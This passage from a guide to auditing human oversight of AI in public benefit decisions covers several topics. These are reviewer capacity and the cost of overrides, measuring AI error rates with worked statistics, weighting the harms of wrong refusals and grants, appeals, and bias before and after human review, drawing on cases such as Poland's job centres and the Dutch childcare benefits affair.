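The auditor compares this with the time a full check takes, meaning one that includes every step in the written procedure. To measure it, the auditor can ask several experienced reviewers to carry out every step on an ordinary mix of claims, with no queue waiting. Suppose the average is eight minutes. Then:

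- Claims the team can fully check in a day: 3,600 ÷ 8 = 450, or 37.5% of 1,200.
- Time needed to check them all: 1,200 × 8 = 9,600 minutes.
- Reviewers needed: 9,600 ÷ 360 = 26.7, so 27 people.

The figure of 450 is an upper limit because it leaves no time for the other 750 claims. If reviewers spend one minute on each claim they don't fully check, the number of full checks falls to 342, or 28.5%. The calculation also leaves out meetings and phone calls. If those take half an hour of each reviewer's six hours, the average time per claim falls from three minutes to two and three-quarters.

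The office might object that eight minutes is too long, and the auditor should take this seriously, since reviewers who know the purpose of the exercise may work slowly. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure. If a full check took five minutes, the team could still complete only 720 checks a day, and the office would need 17 reviewers to check every claim. The team can follow the procedure only if a full check takes three minutes or less.

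This calculation shows that the office can't be doing the checks its procedure requires, and the auditor can report that without testing a single reviewer. It doesn't show how many wrong recommendations reviewers miss, because some errors are obvious in 20 seconds and others would be missed even in a half-hour check. The office could hire 17 more people, or it could reserve full checks for the claims where a mistake would do the most harm and say openly that the rest get a brief look. Just telling the current team to be thorough would leave another 750 claims undecided every day.

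### Peaks and backlogs

Three minutes is an average, and claims don't arrive evenly. Suppose the example office receives 1,800 claims on Monday and 1,050 on each of the other four working days. The weekly total is 6,000, so the daily average is still 1,200.

Monday's claims make up 30% of the week's total. If the team clears them all that day, each gets two minutes, a third less than the weekly average. If two reviewers are also off sick, the time falls to 96 seconds. On the other days, with everyone present, reviewers have nearly three and a half minutes per claim.

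The team could instead keep to three minutes per claim on Monday and leave 600 claims for later. It can decide 1,200 claims a day and receives only 1,050 from Tuesday onwards, so the backlog shrinks by 150 a day and is cleared by Friday evening. Reviewers have more time for each claim, but people who need money for rent wait longer. The plan also has no slack, so one absence during the week would leave claims waiting over the weekend.

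In both versions, with full attendance, the average for the week is three minutes per claim and the backlog on Friday evening is zero, so a monthly management report could not show the difference. The auditor therefore needs the number of claims arriving each hour, the number of reviewers on shift and the age of the oldest undecided claim, over several months that include a holiday period. The auditor should also ask reviewers what managers say when the queue grows. If managers tell them to work faster until the queue is cleared, the time pressure will continue after the peak in arrivals has passed.

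### What an override costs the reviewer

Confirming and overriding seldom take the same amount of time, which the average also fails to show. Suppose reviewers in the invented office must justify each override of the AI in writing, which adds four minutes to the eight-minute check. One override then uses the time allotted to four claims. A reviewer who overrides ten claims in a day spends two hours on them and has less than 2.2 minutes for each of the other 110, so conscientious reviewers fall behind in view of their colleagues.

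Poland's job centres combined this sort of penalty with a severe shortage of time. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes a questionnaire with 24 items. The computer filled in eight from existing records, and counsellors had to complete the other 16 in an interview. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question, and in 2015 most took no more than four minutes. In the year the system started, there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor.

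To change the algorithm's category, counsellors had to type a justification, and they saw a green on-screen warning that the system registered every change. They changed 0.58% of the results. Nearly half of the counsellors had used the option at least once, so many knew how to override but seldom did. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The low override rate is therefore poor evidence that the algorithm was accurate.

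Staff could also influence the result without overriding it. The questionnaire asked what made it hard for the person to find work, and the 22 possible answers did not include homelessness. One counsellor chose "too much competition" for people without an address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the category furthest from the labour market, whatever the automated score. People in that category got very little help, and they couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked or appeal against the result.

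The government decided to scrap the system after a constitutional court ruling in 2018. The ruling concerned whether parliament should have specified the data the system used, not the quality of the counsellors' checks. An auditor who had looked only at overrides would have missed much of what the counsellors were doing, because they exercised their judgement earlier, in the answers they entered. Where reviewers also supply the AI's input, the auditor should observe how reviewers fill in the form as closely as how they respond to the recommendation.

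## Testing the reliability of the outputs that reviewers receive

An override rate as low as the 0.58% in Poland's job centres is hard to interpret unless the auditor also knows how often the system is wrong in the workplace that uses it.

### Why a supplier's score is not enough

A supplier can usually offer a benchmark score, the share of test cases its system got right, but this score depends heavily on the cases chosen. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes. The rate was 43.4% for British consultations between real doctors and actors, and 18.3% for scenarios the researchers had written themselves, even though these contained deliberate traps. A buyer who tested only on those scenarios would have expected less than half the failure rate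 found in the British consultations. None of the consultations were live clinical work, so even the higher figure may not hold in a particular practice.

Test conditions also affect how reliable the results are. The Auditor General of Ontario found that AI scribe vendors produced their test notes offline. The vendors signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but they could have processed the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

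A good system can also become less accurate when it is adapted for use elsewhere. Dutch probation services use a tool called OXREC to estimate how likely a suspect or offender is to reoffend within two years. Its developers built it on data about Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. Its AUC was 0.75 in Sweden but 0.68 in a Dutch validation study. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. One possible reason for the drop is that the Dutch version defined 11 of the 13 inputs differently, for example by counting voluntary work as employment.

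The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security found in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) that since 2018 the probation services' own software had swapped the formulas for people who had been in prison and people who had not, a fault that no benchmark could have revealed. Together with other faults, this put an estimated 21% of cases in the wrong risk category for general reoffending, 14.4% too low and 6.7% too high. The inspectorate calculated these figures by running every possible combination of inputs with and without the faults, not by sampling real cases, so the share of people affected could be higher or lower.

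### Defining an error

The auditor and the office should agree on what counts as an error before anyone looks at a claim. In the invented benefits office, a recommendation could count as wrong if the benefit rules, applied to the documents on file at the time, lead to the opposite decision. Under this definition, a payslip that arrives a week later doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

Small choices in how an error is defined can change the error rate. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, which explains how American states check samples of unemployment benefit claims, defines two rates for wrongful denials. The first counts every improper denial, while the second excludes those the agency had corrected or was correcting and those the claimant successfully appealed. The second is closer to what claimants finally experienced. An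 auditor of AI outputs needs something like the first, because a reviewer still had to deal with the wrong recommendation even if someone corrected it later.

### Drawing the sample

The auditor should draw the sample from a log that records every recommendation before reviewers change anything. In the invented office, the AI makes 24,000 recommendations in a month of 20 working days. The auditor picks 400 at random, so that busy Mondays are included in their natural proportion, and obtains each file as it stood when the AI read it.

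Appeals and overrides are poor substitutes for a random sample, although the office already has records of both. Hardly anyone appeals against a benefit they shouldn't have received, and a list of overrides leaves out every error that reviewers missed.

### Reaching the reference decisions

Two qualified caseworkers now decide each of the 400 claims separately. They see the documents but not the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's decision or each other's answers. Otherwise, automation bias could affect the decisions that the auditor uses to measure the AI. If a full check takes eight minutes, the two caseworkers together need 6,400 minutes, or about 18 six-hour days.

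An auditor who uses only one caseworker to save money can mistake that person's errors for the AI's. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of the 400 claims and the caseworker, independently, on 3%. They will disagree on about 31 claims, and the caseworker will be wrong on about 11 of those. If the auditor counts every disagreement as an AI error, the AI will appear to be wrong 7.7% of the time. The auditor could correct for this if they knew the caseworker's error rate, but they usually don't. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when human reliability is unknown, one fallible judgement per output generally can't establish a system's accuracy without further assumptions.

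The auditor should report how often the two caseworkers agree. Suppose they agree on 376 claims, or 94%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two people who each refused 20% of claims at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. Here it is (0.94 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

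That leaves 24 disputed claims. The caseworkers can discuss them and, if they still disagree, a senior colleague who hasn't seen the AI output can decide. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a similar procedure for checking a set of rule-based test cases. Three reviewers judged 400 randomly chosen items independently before discussing their disagreements.

The auditor should also report how much the error rate depends on how disputes are settled. Suppose both caseworkers contradict the AI on 12 claims, and settling the disputes adds eight more errors, for a total of 20, or 5%. The rate would have been 3% if every dispute had been settled in the AI's favor and 9% if every one had been settled against it. An office with a range that wide may need clearer rules more than a bigger sample.

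Two caseworkers can also agree and both be wrong. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) covers systems that turn questions into database queries, where the reference answers were in doubt. Experts rechecked all 73 suspect answers and 80 randomly chosen ones that nobody had marked as defective, and they had to run each query instead of just reading it. The invented office could similarly have a specialist recalculate a few claims on which the AI and both caseworkers agreed.

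### From 20 errors to a rate

Twenty errors in 400 claims give a rate of 5%, but another random sample might have contained 14 or 27. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty. If the auditor drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson method works well for small percentages. With p as the observed rate, n as the sample size and z = 1.96, the limits are:

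(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 20 errors in 400, this gives a range of about 3.3% to 7.6%. The best estimate is 60 wrong recommendations a day, or six for each reviewer, but the office total could plausibly be between 39 and 91.

The total combines two kinds of error that affect people very differently. Suppose the AI recommends refusing 240 of the 1,200 daily claims, and the sample contains 80 of these refusals, of which five are wrong. Five errors are too few for a firm estimate. The true error rate among refusals could be below 3% or nearly 14%, so the AI could be wrongly recommending refusal for as few as six people a day or as many as 33.

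The remedy is to oversample refusals. The auditor draws another 320 of them at random, and suppose 20 of these are wrong:

| Recommendations | Checked | Wrong | Rate | 95% interval | Wrong per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 320 | 15 | 4.7% | 2.9–7.6% | 45 (27–73) |
| Refusals, first sample | 80 | 5 | 6.3% | 2.7–13.8% | 15 (6–33) |
| Refusals, enlarged sample | 400 | 25 | 6.3% | 4.3–9.1% | 15 (10–22) |

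The auditor can't calculate the overall error rate directly from the enlarged sample, because refusals make up more than half of it but only a fifth of the office's work. Forty errors in 720 claims would be 5.6%. Weighting the error rates for refusals and other claims by their real shares of the work gives the correct figure: 0.2 × 6.25% + 0.8 × 4.69% = 5%. The American programme does this on a large scale. Each state samples 150 denials of each of three types, separately from its sample of payments, and the U.S. Department of Labor weights the results to represent all claims. States must take part, according to *Workers Denied* (2025), a briefing from the American workers' rights group NELP.

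The same problem arises when the auditor compares groups of people. Suppose 40 of the original 400 claims came from people who applied in a second language, and the AI was wrong on four of them. That is 10%, compared with 4.4% for everyone else, but the interval runs from 4% to 23%. The auditor would have to check more of this group's claims to tell whether the AI is wrong about them more often. The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared outcomes with and without an AI tool that summarises interviews. It found no significant difference for the most common nationality, but acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test every characteristic.

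Finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove that there are none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. No errors in 300 claims would be compatible with an error rate near 1%, or 12 wrong recommendations a day in this office. For a group with only 30 claims in the sample, finding no errors would be compatible with a rate of about 10%.

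### Errors that reviewers can and cannot see

The 5% covers only errors that someone can find in the file. A recommendation may follow from the documents and still be wrong because an employer reported the wrong wages. No reviewer could catch that by reading more carefully, so the auditor has to count such errors separately.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical trial in which cardiologists used an experimental AI to help assess 107 patients. In one case, the AI reported an abnormality of the heart muscle that didn't appear in the imaging reports. A doctor could find this error by checking the AI's claim against those reports, and the AI withdrew the claim when questioned. In another case, the AI concluded that two measurements of the heart's pumping strength conflicted and that one must be wrong. Both were accurate,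 and they differed because the patient had been treated between the two tests. The doctors discovered this only by going back to the patient's chart, which the AI couldn't see.

The auditor has to go outside the file to find errors of the second kind. Investigators in the American programme gather facts from claimants, employers and third parties. Under U.S. Department of Labor guidance, they must also decide independently on issues that the agency believes it has resolved. But in 2024 they did not interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of denial cases, depending on the type of denial, compared with 19% of payment cases. Wrongful denials that only the claimant could explain are probably among the hardest errors to find.

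This work is slow, so the invented office might do it for a random 100 of the 400 claims. If investigators found two recommendations that were consistent with the file but factually wrong, that would suggest about 24 more errors a day, with a wide interval of seven to 84. Better reviewers wouldn't reduce that number, but asking claimants for another document might.

Reviewers can miss errors because finding them takes too long. If an error takes six minutes to find, a reviewer who has three minutes can't catch it. The Home Office tool summarised interview transcripts that could run to 50 pages or more, and the summaries didn't indicate where in the transcript each statement came from. For each error in the sample, the auditor should therefore note which document shows the error and how long a caseworker needs to find the passage.

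The Home Office pilot also illustrates why the auditor must sample the outputs that reviewers receive. Specialists checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot found no effect on the quality of decisions, but that result applies only to summaries that passed the check. If the department used the tool without this check, decision-makers would also receive the faulty summaries.

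### Invented facts, omissions and changing answers

A recommendation to grant or refuse is either right or wrong, but a page of generated text can contain many errors. The auditor can check for invented facts by having a caseworker trace each statement back to the source. To check for omissions, the caseworker has to list the facts that matter before reading the AI's version.

Fox and colleagues show how much the measured failure rate depends on the checker's instructions. They had one AI model search the scribes' notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to reject each finding, and a third decided when they disagreed. Under a strict instruction to reject anything defensible, the models found a failure in 27.8% of a sample of 115 notes. When one of the models rechecked the same findings under a lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the figure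 rose to 96.5%.

The researchers don't treat either figure as the true rate. Two clinicians, working separately and without knowing the models' verdicts, upheld 32 of 33 confirmed findings, which suggests that the strict count contained few false alarms. But they judged all 13 rejected findings they saw to be genuine errors. An auditor should write down the standard for confirming errors in advance, with examples, and publish it with the rate. Separating types of error also helps. The strict panel confirmed 32.2% of suspected errors in doses and measurements but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, partly because checking an omission requires judging whether the missing fact belonged in the note.

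Generated answers may also vary when the same case goes through the system twice. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe et al., 2026) recommends testing AI agents over repeated runs and examining the steps they take, since a plausible result can hide a failure along the way. The auditor should calculate the error rate from the stored output that the reviewer saw, and then rerun some claims to measure the variation. Rerunning claims can reveal errors without reference decisions. If the rules permit only one answer and the AI recommends both a grant and a refusal for an identical file, at least one recommendation is wrong. Consistent recommendations can also be wrong, because a system can repeat the same mistake every time.

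### When there is no agreed right answer

Some benefit rules require judgement, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for applying late. If the two caseworkers had to settle on one answer, the AI would appear wrong for recommending a different but reasonable one. They should be able to record that either decision is defensible. The auditor then counts an error only if the recommendation falls outside what the rules allow, and reports how many claims had more than one defensible decision. If the share is large, a single accuracy figure doesn't mean much. Fox and colleagues cite research in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in medical notes were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa.

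To test a prediction of reoffending, the auditor has to look at many people with the same score, because one person's outcome can't show whether the score was accurate. If OXREC gives people a 20% chance of reoffending, about 20 in every 100 of them should reoffend. This match between predicted and actual rates is called calibration. Checking it requires either waiting at least two years or using old records from a time when the caseload may have been different.

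### Updates and drift

An error rate describes the period the sample came from. It can drift, or change over time, when the supplier updates the model, the office changes its settings, the benefit rules change or different people start applying. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier from any of the three scribe products, so they could only date their results. An auditor should record the date, the model version if the supplier discloses it, and the settings and rules in force. The office's contract should require the supplier to announce updates.

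Two kinds of check can catch different causes of drift. The office can keep a fixed set of claims with reference decisions and run it through the AI after every update. Because the claims stay the same, any difference beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the system. But a fixed set gradually goes out of date, so the office also needs to check a small random sample of live claims. The Dutch probation services validated OXREC before introducing it but not periodically afterwards, and their software tests were too weak to expose the swapped formulas. A few test cases with answers calculated by hand from the published formula would probably have exposed the error.

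The live sample has to run for a while before it can show whether the error rate has changed. If the invented office checked 30 claims a week, it would expect 1.5 errors at a rate of 5% and three if the rate had doubled, a difference too small to detect in one week. Over 13 weeks, it would expect about 20 errors at the original rate and 39 at the doubled rate.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) proposes a method in which an auditor uses the AI's confidence scores and the results of past checks to choose which decisions to examine. The method can keep the long-run share of uncorrected errors near a chosen limit, even if the pattern of errors changes. However, it detects errors only in the decisions that are checked, and it assumes that every error in those decisions is corrected. That assumption is reasonable when two caseworkers have eight minutes each, but not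 when a single reviewer has three minutes.

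## Weighing the consequences of error and the effects on people

The invented office's best estimate is 60 wrong recommendations a day, but an undeserved payment and an undeserved refusal count equally in that total. The auditor has to find out how each kind of error affects people to decide which ones reviewers most need to catch, and the office's own files contain only some of that information.

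### What makes one error worse than another

An auditor can compare errors by how badly they hurt each person, how many people they hurt, whether the damage can be undone, how long they go unnoticed and who bears the loss. Wrong refusals are usually more severe, but wrong grants are more common, with 45 a day compared to 15.

Paying arrears may not fully reverse a wrongful refusal, because the office can't undo an eviction or cancel a loan the person took out in the meantime.

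Delay can turn a mild error into a serious one. If the office wrongly grants 500 euros a month and notices after one month, the claimant owes 500 euros. After two years the debt is 12,000 euros, and the claimant has probably spent the money. Delay caused a further problem in Robodebt, where some demands concerned income from years earlier and people no longer had their payslips.

Taxpayers share the cost of a wrong grant in tiny amounts, unless the office reclaims the money, whereas a wrong refusal harms a single household. A wrong refusal also saves the office money, so anyone who looks only at the budget won't notice a problem.

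### Turning harm into points

Suppose the office decides that one wrong refusal does as much harm as ten wrong grants. The 45 wrong grants then score 45 points a day and the 15 wrong refusals score 150. Refusals make up a quarter of the errors but carry 77% of the 195 points. Other weights give other shares:

| Wrong grants that equal one wrong refusal | Points from refusals | Total points | Refusals' share |
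|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 60 | 25% |
| 3 | 45 | 90 | 50% |
| 5 | 75 | 120 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 195 | 77% |
| 20 | 300 | 345 | 87% |

The ranking changes at a weight of three (45 ÷ 15), so people who disagree about whether the right weight is 5 or 20 can still agree that wrong refusals do more harm in total.

The error counts are uncertain too. The auditor's sample was compatible with as few as 10 wrong refusals a day and as many as 73 wrong grants. With those counts, wrong refusals would still account for 58% of the points at a weight of ten, but only 41% at a weight of five. The auditor can report the first result with some confidence and should describe the second as sensitive to the sample.

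The points can also guide how reviewers spend their time. The AI recommends 240 refusals a day, which carry an average of 0.63 points each, about 13 times as many as a recommendation to grant. A full eight-minute check of every refusal would take 1,920 of the team's 3,600 minutes and leave 1¾ minutes for each of the 960 grants. That may be worthwhile, but the auditor would have to test how many more wrong grants get through when reviewers have less time for them.

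An average weight hides how much the harm varies between refusals. If three of the 15 leave a family unable to pay rent and count 40 points each, while the other 12 delay a small top-up and count 2.5 each, the total is still 150. The three serious refusals account for 120 of those points, so the office might do more good by finding claimants who have no other income than by checking all refusals equally.

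### Who should set the weights

Deciding how many wrong grants are as bad as one wrong refusal is a value judgement. An auditor has no special authority to make it, and the software vendor has even less. The senior officials responsible for the benefit should choose the weights, within any priorities set by law, after hearing from claimants and the advice organisations that help them. They should write down their reasons before anyone sees the error counts. The auditor then checks those reasons and reports any plausible weight that would reverse the conclusion.

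A serious objection to using points at all is that they let a benefit elsewhere offset harm to one person. A change that prevented 20 wrong grants and caused one more wrong refusal would improve the office's total by ten points but do nothing for the person refused. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, offers a method for EU-funded researchers that avoids this. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numeric scores or averages across rights. Mantelero's document is ethics advice and not official EU guidance, but its caution makes sense here. The office can use points to decide where to look first and still set a separate minimum detection rate for wrongful refusals that no saving elsewhere can offset.

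### Learning from the people affected

Even carefully chosen weights are guesses until someone asks claimants what happened to them. Following up closed cases is probably the most informative method, because the auditor chooses whom to ask instead of waiting for people to come forward. The auditor might pick 200 refused claims at random, three months after the decision, and have an interviewer from outside the office call each claimant. The interviewer would ask how they paid their bills, whether they understood the letter and, if they didn't appeal, why not.

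Some people won't answer, and they may include those who suffered most, since someone who has lost their home is hard to reach. Suppose 120 of the 200 respond and 30 of them fell behind on rent. That is 25% of those who answered, but the figure for all 200 could be from 15%, if nobody else fell behind, to 55%, if everyone else did. The auditor should report that range and try to narrow it with letters, evening calls and interpreters.

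Longer interviews with a few people can reveal harms that nobody thought to ask about, such as a parent giving up a job because the childcare money stopped. Advice centres can help find interviewees, although they only know people who looked for help. The interviewer should explain that taking part won't affect the person's claim. If a conversation suggests that a refusal was wrong, the auditor should tell the person how to reopen the case, not just record it.

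Complaints take less work to study and can arrive early. Five complaints in a week about the same unread medical certificate may lead the auditor to a fault that a random sample would take months to reveal. But the number of complaints depends heavily on how easy it is to complain. An office that introduces an online form may receive twice as many without making more mistakes.

### Why few appeals can hide many errors

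A successful appeal is stronger evidence of error than a complaint, because an official has re-examined the case and found the decision wrong. But people who appeal aren't a random sample of those refused. They need to understand the refusal letter, believe they can win, and have the time and energy to try.

In a month of 20 working days, the invented office's AI recommends 4,800 refusals, of which about 300 are wrong. Suppose, for simplicity, that reviewers confirm all 4,800. Thirty wrongly refused people and 30 rightly refused people appeal, and 20 of the 60 appeals succeed. A manager could divide the 20 successes by the 4,800 refusals and report an error rate of 0.4%, while a critic could divide them by the 60 appeals and report 33%. The true rate is 300 out of 4,800, or 6.25%.

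Appeal counts can mislead even more when the auditor compares groups. Suppose 60 of the 300 wrongly refused people applied in a second language, and 2% of them appeal, compared with 12% of the other 240. Only about one of the 30 appeals will come from a second-language claimant, although they received a fifth of the wrong refusals. A fall in appeals could mean that decisions have improved or that people have given up. To tell which, the auditor needs the random sample of decisions and the follow-up calls.

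### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

An official who looked only at case records could have mistaken the Dutch childcare benefits scandal for successful enforcement. During the 2010s, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their benefits. A missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill could cost a family its entire allowance for the year. Over several years, this often added up to tens of thousands of euros. Families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes.

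*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) lists the affair among scandals in which automated systems led to discriminatory outcomes. It cites Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, *Xenophobic machines*, which found that one factor in the authority's risk model was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. A civil servant reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation of why a score was high, and so had no good way to question it.

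Appeals didn't expose the problem for years, because the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. A decision against a parent who lost in court would have appeared in the statistics as correct. Parents who asked for their files sometimes received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

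Much of the harm came from the harsh rule and from how officials and judges applied it, so a fairer model alone wouldn't have prevented that harm. Two qualified caseworkers who applied the rules as the courts then read them would have agreed with many of the demands, and the audit would have recorded no error in those cases. Interviews with the parents would have revealed the damage much sooner. An auditor who finds that correct decisions are ruining people should report the harm, even if no criterion covers it.

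### Finding out, contesting and reaching a person

People can't correct an error if they don't know how the office reached its decision. Deployers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to tell the people concerned that they are using AI, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). For many significant decisions, Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

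One way an auditor can test whether refusal letters are clear is to give 20 recent ones, with the names removed, to people who have never worked in the office. The auditor then asks them whether an AI played a part, why the office refused the claim and what to do next. A sentence about "automated tools" on the website wouldn't help someone who only has the letter.

Next, the auditor follows the appeal route in the letter and records how long it takes to reach someone with the power to change the decision. Helpline staff who can only repeat the reason for refusal don't count. The auditor also checks past cases to see how often appeals changed the decision and how long people waited. If an appeal takes eight weeks and the rent is due in two, a successful claimant gets back payments but may already have lost the flat.

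Whoever decides the appeal also needs to judge the case afresh. In the invented office, the appeals officer sees the whole file. If the AI's recommendation and the reviewer's confirmation are on the first page, the officer starts out knowing that two earlier checks favoured refusal. The auditor could recommend that appeals officers read the claimant's evidence and record a provisional answer before they see the recommendation or the confirmation.

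### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a high-risk system. The assessment describes how the system could affect people's rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. It exempts systems for critical infrastructure.

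Under the article in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system and state how long and how often it will do so. It must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also explain how human oversight will work and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and updates the assessment when circumstances change.

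The duty starts on 2 December 2027. Deployers will have to use an official questionnaire, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a draft until 15 January 2027. Public authorities that want to begin earlier can follow the five phases in *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights.

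Amendments published by the Council of the EU (2026) let deployers reuse relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment. This saves work, but an office that mostly copies its privacy paperwork may leave out harms such as missed rent. In a study of five high-risk areas, including public benefits, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that organisations' existing impact assessments did not systematically consider risks to fundamental rights.

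Auditors can best use the assessment as a set of predictions to check. Suppose the invented office promised in its assessment to fully review every claim. The capacity calculation shows that the team can complete at most 450 full checks a day, so the description of oversight is wrong and the office has to correct it. The auditor can also compare the predicted harms with what claimants report in follow-up calls.

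### An experiment with fair and biased advice

Discrimination is one of the risks that human review is supposed to reduce. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, tested this with 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2025) gives the full account.

The researchers first recruited 528 people to play applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which stood in for job performance. They also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict how well applicants would do. The "generic" AI used gender, nationality, age, education, income and a questionnaire-based interview score, and it favoured men and, less strongly,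 Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers had 460 professionals decide without AI, showed 474 the fair AI's grades, and showed 477 the generic AI's grades. They told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

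Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, so the warning made no measurable difference. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI strongly favored one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They would have earned more by always following the AI.

Yet participants with the generic AI selected fewer Italians than those who decided alone. Weak influence can have this effect because the advice repeatedly pushed in the same direction. An auditor therefore can't assume that reviewers who often disagree with a biased system have neutralised its bias.

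The gender result is less clear. Without AI, participants favoured women. Gaudeul and colleagues write in their conference paper that this preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic one. One passage of the full report instead describes less gender discrimination with either AI. In both versions, the generic AI moved choices towards men.

German participants still favoured German applicants when they used the fair AI, so removing gender and nationality from the software wasn't enough to make the final choices neutral. But participants' preferences did not have a stronger effect with AI than without it, which eased the researchers' worry that people might use neutral advice to discriminate more precisely.

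Thirteen participants then gave hour-long interviews, which help explain the results. They generally put their employer's interests first, and one gave the reason: "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most didn't know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. The survey gives auditors reason to doubt self-reported reliance on AI, because participants who said they had relied on it were no more likely to have followed its advice.

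The experiment used five minutes of adding numbers in place of a real job, and participants criticised the choice of applicant details and the format of the advice. An auditor therefore can't use it to estimate how much bias to expect in a real office. But it gives a good reason to measure bias after people have made their decisions, as Gaudeul and colleagues recommend, and not only in the software.

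### When review reduces bias

Real recruiters in Denmark did better. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a recruitment company where one of the researchers works. An AI suggested candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters could use the list or search for themselves. The researchers divided the contact rate for women in the CV database by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates and a lower figure means women were contacted at a lower rate than men.

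Where recruiters looked at the AI's list, its top candidates scored 0.71. The candidates recruiters contacted from that list scored 0.79, and the score rose to 0.85 once recruiters added people from their own searches. Recruiters who skipped the list scored 0.81. Human review therefore appears to have reduced the AI's bias without eliminating it.

The comparison isn't a randomised experiment, because recruiters decided when to use the list and may have used it for some kinds of job more than others. The score also doesn't account for how well candidates fit the vacancy. The result may differ from the JRC's partly because Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, while the JRC's participants saw gender and nationality on the screen.

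Time may also matter. The groups became more balanced as recruiters looked more closely, from the CVs they glimpsed, to those they opened, to the people they contacted. Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers suggest this could explain why the scores varied from month to month. They didn't test this, but an auditor could do so by comparing busy and quiet weeks.

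### Comparing groups before and after review

The two studies point in different directions, so an auditor can't assume that review makes decisions fairer or less fair. EDPS defines effective oversight by its real effect on outcomes, including fairness. To measure that effect, the auditor needs the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's final decision and the reference decision for each sampled claim.

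A month in the invented office might look like this. Each percentage is out of the people in that group who qualify for the benefit, since only they can be wrongly refused.

| | Second-language claimants | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People who qualify | 1,800 | 16,800 |
| Wrong refusals the AI recommends | 60 (3.3%) | 240 (1.4%) |
| Wrong refusals that reviewers correct | 10 | 120 |
| Wrong refusals that reviewers add | 30 | 60 |
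| Wrong refusals after review | 80 (4.4%) | 180 (1.1%) |

Reviewers reduce the total from 300 to 260, but second-language claimants are worse off than if nobody had reviewed their claims. Reviewers correct fewer of the AI's mistakes in this group and add more of their own, perhaps because unusual documents take longer to read. Before review, these claimants are a little over twice as likely as others to face a wrong refusal, and afterwards they are about four times as likely.

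Comparing only the AI's recommendations would have understated this gap, and final decisions alone wouldn't have shown whether the AI, the reviewers or both caused it. The office needs to know the cause because retraining the software won't change how reviewers treat unfamiliar paperwork. In practice, the auditor would estimate these figures from a sample with extra second-language claims.

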